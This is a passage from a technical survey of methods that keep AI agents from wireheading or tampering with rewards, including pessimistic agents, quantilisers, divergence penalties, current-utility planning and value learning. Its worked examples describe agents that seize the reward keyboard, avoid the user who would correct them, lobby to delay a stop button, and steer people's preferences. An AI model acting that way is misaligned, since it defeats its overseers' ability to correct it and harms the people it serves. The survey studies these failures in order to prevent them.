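The main safety result concerns an *unprecedented event*, such as the household robot setting fire to the kitchen for the first time. Call the event $E$ and the true world model $\mu$. Now imagine a second model, $\mu_E$, which makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Let $w(\mu)$ be the weight that the agent gives the true model at the start, and let $c_E$ be the starting weight of $\mu_E$ divided by $w(\mu)$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

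$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The agent therefore keeps $\mu_E$ in its set if $\beta$ is close enough to 1. Any plan that causes $E$ at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses a different plan or asks the mentor.

The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of $\mu_E$. If that weight is 0.002, an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ has no guarantee, because the formula gives a negative number. With $\beta = 0.9999$, the guarantee is 95 per cent.

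The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. It only has to be detectable from the agent's history by a program with the same kind of time and memory limits as the world models. This is a large advantage over hand-written penalties, but the rule also applies to harmless new events. Carrying a box along a new route is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot won't take the route until its mentor has tried it.

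### Pessimism about tampering

Cohen and Hutter also argued informally that pessimism discourages wireheading. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward at a keyboard. Under one model, the reward is whatever somebody types. Under another, the reward is how satisfied the operators are. These correspond to the proximal and distal theories of reward. With invented figures, the choice looks like this:

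| Plan | Reward is what is typed (weight 0.8) | Reward is satisfaction (weight 0.2) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the keyboard | 1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Work honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

An agent that maximises the average takes over the keyboard, while a pessimistic agent works honestly. The averaging agent might also tamper once to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent has no incentive to run that experiment if it judges the experiment by its worst case.

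This works only while the satisfaction model is in the set, which requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.8. With $\beta = 0.79$, the set contains only the keyboard model, and the agent tampers. Honest work doesn't change the weights, because both models predict the same rewards for it, but an accident can change them. Suppose the agent sees an operator type 1 instead of the intended 0.7, and it receives a reward of 1. If this is a hundred times more likely under the keyboard model, the weight of the satisfaction model falls from 0.2 to about 0.0025. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ then drops that model and tampers. The theorem still offers some protection, since the agent itself has never tampered, but only if $\beta$ is high enough to keep the corresponding $\mu_E$ in the set.

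Cohen and Hutter wrote that they did not claim to have settled the matter. The theorem has demanding conditions of its own:

- The true world model must be among those the agent considers.
- The mentor must be safe. Nothing in the theorem stops the mentor from causing a catastrophe, and after that the event is no longer unprecedented.
- The agent must be able to update and compare all its models, which is feasible only when the collection is very simple.

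The computing requirement also affects safety, because an approximation that tracks only a few models may leave out the improbable ones that make the agent cautious.

### Cautious bounds on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, moved the pessimism out of the agent and into a *guardrail*, a separate check that blocks an action if it is too likely to cause harm. They compared the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. The committee's average estimate of the risk may be too low if the member with the correct theory is in the minority, but the highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as that member's.

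A single outlandish theory would then block everything, so the guardrail uses only theories with enough weight. It ranks all the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Bengio and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest estimate in the set is never below the true probability of harm.

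Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and give an action a 1, 5 and 90 per cent chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is about 11 per cent. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the third theory is excluded and the guardrail's estimate is 5 per cent, less than the average. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the third theory stays and the estimate is 90 per cent. If the true theory started with a weight of 0.1 and the designers want 95 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005.

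They tested the guardrail in a small game in which the agent repeatedly chooses among ten options for up to 25 steps. The game "explodes" if a reward is too high, so seeking reward leads the agent towards the most dangerous options. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. Values in between gave results similar to a guardrail that averaged the theories. The bound is correct, but this experiment gives little reason to expect the guardrail to balance safety and usefulness better than averaging does.

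A limit on the risk of each step also permits a large total risk. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93 per cent.

An agent might tamper with the record of harm, just as it might tamper with its reward. One theory is that the record shows whether harm *occurred*, and another is that it shows only whether somebody *recorded* harm. The two theories make identical predictions until the recording first fails, so a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ takes both into account. If tampering counts as harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once the recording has failed, that theory is likely to lose weight, as the satisfaction model did after the typing error.

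Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to using such a guardrail in practice. Designers would have to approximate the weights with machine learning, and the agent might learn to find actions whose danger the approximation misses.

### Quantilisers

Conservatism can also work without world models, by keeping the agent close to what people already do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. The example was an agent that has to make money on the stock market, with a goal that ignores whether the agent causes a crash.

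Taylor's *quantiliser* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, $D$, such as the trading plans that competent people would make. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 1$, it imitates the people. As $q$ approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser limited to plans people might make.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the central property. The best fraction has a total probability of $q$ under $D$, so the quantiliser has to divide each of those probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. It gives all other actions a probability of zero. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was: $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

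$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

Nobody needs to know the cost. Suppose one human trading plan in 10,000 causes a crash that costs society 1,000,000, so the expected cost of imitating people is 100. Suppose the profits of human plans are spread evenly between 0 and 2,000. In the worst case, the plan that causes the crash is also among the most profitable.

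| $q$ | Average profit | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 1,990 | 10,000 | −8,010 |

The guarantee here is best when $q$ is about 0.32. Finding that value requires an estimate of the expected cost of human behaviour, which is much easier to get than a list of everything that could go wrong.

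Taylor proved that if the goal omits only costs, no other strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantiliser. But goals can also omit benefits. Suppose traders regularly make an unprofitable trade that keeps the market stable. The quantiliser ranks this trade low and stops making it. Carey showed that when the omitted part of the goal can be arbitrarily good or bad, quantilisers have no guarantee and only plain imitation has one.

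The $1/q$ limit applies only to a single choice. If an agent quantilises each of ten steps separately with $q = 0.1$, a sequence that people would follow once in ten billion tries could become certain. Designers can avoid this by quantilising over whole plans, but that is harder to compute. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a version of this in small, fully described worlds.

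Carey tested quantilisers on three games in which the agent's score differed from the true objective. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned its score for leaning forwards. In another, a pinball player could keep the ball trapped between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilisers learned from human play, and in all three games they did better on the true objective than agents that maximised the score. They did much better than plain imitation only in the hopping game, at $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee.

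*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. There are records of humans trading, but none of people doing tasks that are beyond them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, doesn't expect the benefits of quantilisers to outweigh the drawbacks, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where the score is accurate.

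### When the reward itself is corrupted

Randomising can also protect an agent against false rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, described a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In their model, every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the agent observes only

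$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is the corruption in that state. In most states $C_s$ changes nothing. In the shower it turns every true reward into 1.

Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If no form of corruption is ruled out, then for every world there is a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ while the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 per step. *Regret* is the true reward that an agent misses compared with the best possible policy. Everitt and colleagues used the mirror worlds to prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. Without further information, the robot has as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes as the reward from the shower.

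Designers therefore have to assume something about the corruption, for example that it affects only a few states. Even with this assumption, an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise the *true* reward can have nearly the highest possible regret. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, which may be one of the few corrupted ones.

A quantilising agent instead picks at random among all states with an observed reward above some threshold, goes there and stays. If $m$ of the $|S|$ states are corrupted, the best threshold is $1-\sqrt{m/|S|}$, and the average regret per step is at most

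$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{m/|S|}\right)^2$$

With 10 corrupted states out of 10,000, the threshold is 0.968. At least 316 states reach it, and at most 10 of those are corrupted. An agent that chooses at random among them therefore has at least a 96.8 per cent chance of choosing an honest state, where it earns at least 0.968, so its regret is at most about 0.06. The result assumes that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state it likes. If nearly all the high rewards are false, choosing at random among them gives little protection.

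Randomising helps because a maximiser seeks out the highest observed rewards, which are often false. It would not help if states were corrupted at random. Everitt and colleagues compared randomising to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, a method that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling means that no particular list is reliably slow to sort.

The agent has to randomise over states rather than actions, though. Suppose 99 of its 100 actions lead to the shower and one leads to an honest job that gives almost as much reward. An agent that sometimes picks a random action will nearly always end up in the shower. An agent that picks at random between the two states does the honest job half the time.

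A more complete solution is to let the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. A robot in the kitchen can ask a person whether it is good to stand in the shower, and the short circuit can't affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues proved that if at most 10 states corrupt what the agent learns there, it can use a majority vote to work out the true reward of any state it can ask about from more than 20 states. This works only if the false answers are tied to particular states, so it doesn't help when the person is mistaken and gives the same wrong answer everywhere.

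### Divergence penalties in language-model training

Developers of language models already use a form of closeness. They first train a model to predict text, and then train it further with rewards, which often come from a second model that predicts human approval. To keep the model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty based on the *KL divergence* between its new policy $\pi$ and its earlier one, $\pi_0$:

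$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y)] - \lambda \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum is over possible answers $y$. It is zero when the policies are identical and large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave. A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the best policy under this penalty:

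$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the earlier model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

Suppose the earlier model gives a flattering but false answer 1 per cent of the time, and the reward for it is 1 point higher than for any other answer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the trained model gives the false answer 7 per cent of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it does so 99.6 per cent of the time. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ would give it at most 10 per cent of the time. The divergence penalty has no such fixed limit, but under both methods an answer the earlier model would never give still has zero probability.

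### Closeness to an imitator

The earlier model only imitates people, however, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator does not necessarily keep an agent safe. Suppose a careful engineer would never delete a backup, but an imitator, uncertain about this, gives deletion a probability of 1 per cent. By the usual measure in training, the imitator is an excellent copy, with a divergence of only 0.01. An agent that also deletes the backup 1 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the engineer.

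They proved a stronger result for an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of how people behave and gives simpler theories more weight. When something happens for the first time, this imitator gives some probability to people switching to a simple new behaviour. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, that probability is about one in a million. Adopting the new behaviour then adds about 20 bits, or 14 in the natural units used above, to an agent's total divergence, however long the behaviour lasts. Maximising reward is a simple behaviour in this sense, so the agent could wait for a new situation and then do what the penalty was supposed to prevent. More training data would hardly help, because simple new events keep occurring.

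To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a chat. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a fixed limit on total divergence from the original model. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply was scored as neutral, earning the teacher half a point. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because further silence was then easy to predict.

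With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. A limit of 10 still allows behaviour that the original model would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original teacher above the trained one 85 per cent of the time at a limit of 10, and 89 per cent at a limit of 20.

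Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that current systems were too weak to test the theorem directly, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. Silence is also simple in its own right, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple *because* it maximises reward. In practice, developers often watch the average divergence per token, but the experiment supports watching the total instead. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the limit of 20 on total divergence, a larger share of the teacher's replies was empty.

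Their remedy is a *pessimistic imitator*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory of what people would do gives it, instead of averaging over the theories. If one theory gives "wait" and "act" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person does. An agent close to the imitator is therefore at least as close to the real person, and can never do something the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build such an imitator for a language model.

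### Comparing visited states instead of actions

Even when the trusted policy is trustworthy, a policy that acts similarly can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose a trusted robot steps left or right with equal probability, and a new one steps right 55 per cent of the time. The divergence is only 0.005 per step. After 1,000 steps, however, the new robot is on average 100 steps to the right of where it started. The trusted robot would get that far right in fewer than one run in 1,000.

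Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore proposed comparing how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. They assume that the reward the designers wrote, called the *proxy*, has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward wherever the trusted policy goes. Let $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ be the agent's improvements over the trusted policy in proxy and true reward, measured in standard deviations. They proved that

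$$\Delta R \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta\tilde R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

$\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the trusted policy. A value of 1 means that the situations the agent meets are, on average, twice as common for it as for the trusted policy. If $r$ is 0.8, $\chi^2$ is 1 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ were 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound would be −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

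This measure is also much stricter than KL divergence about rare situations. A situation 1,000 times as common for the agent as for the trusted policy has a weight of 999 under $\chi^2$, but only 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) under KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. A traffic controller that earned reward for average speed learned to block motorway slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. An insulin controller saved money on insulin but harmed the patient's health. A robot that had to water tomatoes could earn reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered to it. This is a simple case of wireheading. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Both penalties in the table use $\chi^2$.

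| Setting | No penalty | Trusted policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | same | – |

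Either penalty prevented the worst results, but for insulin and the pandemic, agents that stayed close to the trusted policy in their actions did no better than that policy. Comparing states made the largest difference for the insulin controller, where slightly smaller doses add up to dangerous blood sugar levels. The two comparisons differ for a language-model agent that takes many steps with tools, but they are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because its answer doesn't lead to any further states.

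The researchers used the true reward to pick the best of several penalty weights, as Krakovna and colleagues did in their tests of baselines. The theorem suggests a weight, but calculating it requires knowing the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

Unlike an impact penalty, a penalty on visited states covers the quiet edit to a memory cell. If the trusted policy never alters the cell, states with an altered cell have zero probability under that policy, and the divergence is infinite if the agent reaches one. This holds only if the state description includes the cell. Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate the divergence with a neural network trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the trusted policy's. An agent could therefore escape the penalty by finding states that the network wrongly classifies as typical of the trusted policy.

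## Judging plans by the agent's present utility function

An older remedy for wireheading changes how the agent scores its plans. For each plan, the agent predicts what the world will be like and scores that prediction with the utility function it holds now. It does not ask what reward it will receive. (A *utility function* turns states or courses of events into numbers, as a reward function does, but the agent computes it instead of receiving the result as a signal.)

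Suppose a robot has to bring diamonds to a storeroom, and it earns a point per step for each diamond its camera detects there. It can fetch the one diamond nearby or tape a photograph of five diamonds over the lens.

| Plan | Predicted reward per step | Predicted diamonds in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Tape up the photograph | 5 | 0 |

A robot that maximises predicted reward tapes up the photograph, while one that values diamonds and judges plans by the predicted state of the room fetches the diamond. The second robot can predict that the photograph would bring more reward, but it doesn't use reward to choose a plan.

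### Utility over histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called agents of this kind *observation-utility maximisers*. Designers give the agent a utility function $U$ over its whole history $h$, which contains everything it has done and observed. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U(h)$$

Because the history includes the agent's actions, $U$ can give 0 to a history in which the robot put up a photograph and then saw five diamonds. A function that only counted the diamonds in the latest image would give the same history 5.

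*Embedded Agency* explains the change with a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants a high output from the box will try to take control of it, even if the box punishes such attempts. But if the agent uses the current box to score the predicted outcome of each plan, the plan to tamper with the box gets a low score.

### Utility over a model of the world

A utility function over complete histories is hard to write, because it has to recognise every way of producing a false image. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, divided the work into two steps. The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment, and then computes utility from the states of the world in that model. Since it can't be sure of those states, it averages over them:

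$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible sequence of hidden states. Suppose the robot has covered its lens in an empty storeroom, and its model gives a 2 per cent chance that somebody has since brought in a diamond. The utility is then 0.02, whatever the camera shows.

Hibbard gave the analogy of a dog owner who cannot see or hear the dogs and concludes that they are resting in the kitchen. The owner cares about the dogs in this mental model, and so has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate.

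In one of Hibbard's two examples, a variable that the agent can observe takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent gets 1 point whenever its previous action matches the variable. If it watches the variable, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it replaced its observations with false ones, it could only guess and would average 0.5, so the agent leaves its observations alone.

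Hibbard did not prove this for agents in general. The examples also depend on the environment being random. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it loses this reason to keep its camera clear.

### When the agent can change its utility function

The robot might also rewrite the function itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrated this with a chess agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can make its utility function return 1 for everything. They compared three agents, which differ in how they evaluate the future:

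| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | How it predicts its later behaviour | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future one | with or without the change | makes the function always return 1 |
| Ignorant | the present one | as if nothing had changed | is indifferent, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | the present one | with the change | keeps playing to win |

The realistic agent doesn't type the command, because its later self would be satisfied with any move and would lose games. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with the best policy, it will keep acting optimally by its original utility function, whatever policies it later adopts. Hibbard had earlier proved a weaker result, for an agent that changes itself only if it strictly gains from it.

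The later work by Everitt and Hutter on reward tampering calls this approach *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function. They traced it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for a program that can rewrite its own code. Let $S_t$ be the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function installed at that step. At step $k$, an ordinary reward maximiser and a current-RF agent maximise the expected values of

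$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

respectively. The only difference is the index on $\Theta$. The first agent can raise its total by changing future reward functions, while the second uses $\Theta_k$ throughout, and it can't alter $\Theta_k$ because that function was already in place before it acted.

In the grid with one diamond and two rocks, an ordinary maximiser sets the reward for both kinds of stone to 1 and collects 3 points per step. If the current reward function gives 1 point for a diamond and −1 for a rock, a current-RF agent values bringing in all three stones at $1 - 2 = -1$ and bringing in only the diamond at 1, so it leaves the reward settings unchanged.

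This removes one motive for changing the reward function, but an agent might still rewrite it, for example to convince others that it will cooperate. Everitt and Hutter therefore assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. They also assume that it scores states of the world, not later reward functions.

### Resistance to correction

The same reasoning leads an agent to protect a bad utility function as well as a good one. Suppose the function installed in the grid wrongly gives 1 point for a rock and −1 for a diamond until the agent visits the user. Over the next 100 steps, the agent can earn 200 points by keeping two rocks in the goal area. If the user corrects the function, the agent will later keep only the diamond there, which the present function scores at −100. An agent that plans for this change will go out of its way to avoid the user.

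Everitt and Hutter distinguish this agent from one that *ignores* future changes to its reward function. The second agent predicts its later behaviour as if it would keep using its present function. It expects 200 points whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the meeting. Once the user has corrected the function, the agent collects diamonds.

This answers the objection, but the agent no longer protects its reward function from accidents or strangers. Everitt and colleagues had listed the same indifference as a danger, because their ignorant agent might damage its own program. Such an agent can also waste effort, for instance by moving rocks into the goal area and later taking them out again. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to let people change it. Training with Q-learning may naturally produce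 agents that ignore changes to their reward function, whereas some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm, may produce agents that plan for them.

Another reply is to compensate the agent for being corrected. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory. A petrol car earns it 2 points and an electric car 1 point. When people press a button to stop petrol production, the reward for a petrol car falls to −2. The factory makes ten cars per step, so each step of delay is worth $20 - 10 = 10$ points to the agent. Each step of lobbying uses the capacity to make one car, which is worth 2 points, so lobbying is worthwhile even if it takes four steps to gain one step of delay. In the simulations, the agent lobbied whenever it had any power to postpone the button press.

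Raising the post-press reward for electric cars to 2 removed the incentive exactly, but raising it to 2.5 made the agent lobby for an *earlier* button press. Designers are unlikely to guess the right number in advance, so Holtman, building on an idea of Armstrong's, has the agent calculate the compensation itself when people press the button. Holtman proved that this works in a large set of worlds, but not in hostile ones, where other forces may be strong enough to break the mechanism.

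### Value reinforcement learning

Designers who know from the start that they can't write the right utility function could give the agent several candidates and let it learn which one is right. But if the agent plans ahead and scores every plan by its present best guess, it has a reason to stop learning, because its later self might pursue a different guess.

Dewey proposed a *value learner*, which scores each possible history with the beliefs about utility that it would hold by then:

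$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The forum post *value learners and wireheading* argues that value learning doesn't allow wireheading in the traditional sense. The designers' rule $P(U \mid h)$ determines how the agent's beliefs change, so editing a memory cell would not count as learning. But the agent might arrange to see evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this kind of manipulation and notes that an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones.

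Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent wireheading in an agent that learns from rewards. The agent treats a reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$. If it receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every candidate for which $u(s)$ isn't $r$.

With that change alone, the agent would still tamper with the reward signal and then conclude that people wanted whatever it had done. Every remaining candidate utility function gives the state a utility of exactly $r$, so maximising expected utility is the same as maximising expected reward.

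Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict its actions. The agent has two forecasts for each state. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will *receive* reward $r$, which takes tampering into account. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the state's true utility is $r$, according to the agent's present beliefs about $u$. The agent may take an action only if, for every state $s$ that could result and every reward $r$,

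$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is a two-thirds chance that people want diamonds and a one-third chance that they want rocks. The stone people want has a utility of 1, and the other has a utility of −1.

| Plan | Chance of receiving a reward of 1 | Chance that the utility is 1 | Expected reward | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a diamond | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | yes |
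| Deliver a rock | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | yes |
| Deliver a rock and fix the signal at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | no |

The restriction leads the robot to deliver a diamond instead of choosing the third plan. The designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering, because the mismatch between the two forecasts reveals them.

The theorem is that under this restriction the value of an action becomes

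$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The reward drops out of the calculation, so the agent ranks its permitted actions by the states they lead to and by its *present* beliefs $C(u)$ about utility. This happens because, when the forecasts agree, the agent can't expect its choice of action to shift its beliefs about $u$ in any particular direction. It can still learn from the reward that actually arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking the fridge for milk, where you should learn whether there is any from seeing it, not from deciding to look.

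The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences as an open problem.
- The two forecasts agree wherever the signal is honest. Designers have to construct the agent's beliefs so that this holds.
- At least one available action satisfies the condition.
- The candidate utility functions don't themselves value a tampered signal. If the robot thinks people may simply want the signal to read 1, the two forecasts can agree even when it tampers.

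To learn the right function, the agent also needs a signal that stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to interfere, but doesn't rule out corrupting the signal by accident. If the robot thought people were equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, an action that swapped rewards of 1 and −1 would pass the test, because both forecasts would still be one-half. The robot would then learn the opposite of what people want.

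Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a world with 20 states, 10 candidate utility functions and three ways to distort the signal. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose the distortion that gave it the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent could choose only permitted actions, which under most settings included no distortions. Knowing two states where the signal was undistorted was enough to work out consistent beliefs. The test shows that the condition can work when designers can list every state and utility function, but it doesn't show how closely the forecasts would have to agree in a system that only approximates them.

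### Finding the diamonds in the model

The robot can only value diamonds if its model of the world contains them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes what happens when an agent replaces its model with a better one. A utility function defined over objects in the old model can't score states in the new one until the agent or someone else translates it. Sometimes this is easy, as when utility depends on temperature and the new model explains temperature as the movement of atoms. Utility then depends on that movement. But suppose the robot's first model has a single category for clear, hard stones, and its second distinguishes diamonds from artificial stones that look the same. The old function doesn't determine which of these stones the robot should value.

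Hibbard accepted that designers have to describe what they care about before they know what the agent's model will look like. They might give the agent a person's name and photographs and ask it to keep that person healthy. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard thought that designers know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that will match. This is plausible for diamonds or a named person, but a matching description is harder to write for a concept such as happiness, and harder still when the model is a neural network whose internal states the designers can't read. *Embedded Agency* warns that an unreliable way of recognising people could bring wireheading back.

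### Misleading inputs

Judging plans by the present utility function removes the agent's incentive to change that function, but doesn't guarantee that the function receives accurate information. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that their chess agent might still alter the chess program to report false wins, which the present function would score as real ones.

One of two remedies that Everitt and Hutter later consider is a reward function that takes the whole history into account, as Dewey's does. A suitable function always exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task, since the function can reward the agent only for following that policy. But designers who knew the policy could program it directly.

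The other remedy follows Hibbard and scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. If the robot put up the photograph itself, an accurate model will include that fact. This works only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the storeroom holds a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. An agent that plans for such changes may resist having its model retrained, much as it resists having its reward function corrected.

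A function that evaluates some beliefs incorrectly also gives the agent a reason to seek out those beliefs. Even a function that evaluates them all correctly can't use information the agent never receives. If somebody else fills the storeroom with glass and no observation distinguishes glass from diamonds, the robot will believe it has succeeded.

### Steering the feedback

If the designers have the robot value whatever people want, it can increase its utility by changing people's wants. Suppose ten rocks lie beside the storeroom and the nearest diamond is deep underground. The robot could do well by persuading people to want rocks. *Embedded Agency* gives the extreme case of a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. An agent that judges plans by its present utility function might still hand out the drug, because people would then be easy to satisfy, and it could do so without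 changing its utility function or deceiving itself.

The consistency condition would block some of this. If the robot could predict that persuasion would make people reward it for a rock, its expected reward would rise to 1 while its expected utility stayed at one-third, so the condition would rule out persuading them. But it covers only a single choice, and it treats what people want as a fixed fact for the robot to discover. A more direct approach is to compute the reward from feedback that the agent could not have influenced.

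## Rewards computed for a counterfactual world

A robot has to bring whichever stones its owner requests in a note. Rocks are easy to collect and diamonds are hard to reach, so a note for rocks is worth 10 points to the robot and a note for diamonds is worth 1. If the owner is going to write the note in an hour, the robot's best plan is to write "rocks" on it first. If the owner wrote the note an hour ago, and the score depends on the original text, the robot gains nothing by forging it.

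*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to introduce a less obvious instruction. The robot must do what its owner *would have* asked for in an hour's time if nobody had switched it on. It can still forge a note, but the forgery isn't evidence of what the owner would have written.

A score of this kind is a counterfactual utility. It uses a counterfactual to define the agent's goal, whereas the inaction baseline uses one to measure impact. The agent has no motive to influence anything the score leaves out, though it may still do so by accident.

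### Indifference methods

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several ways to make an agent indifferent to an event. Its example is a robot at a concert where half the visitors are too young to drink. At the door, the robot can give a visitor a wristband, refuse one, or check the visitor's ID, which loses it 1 point. A visitor's appearance indicates their age correctly two times in three. If the robot relies on appearance, there is a 1 per cent chance that a person checks the ID afterwards, corrects any mistake and deducts a point. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

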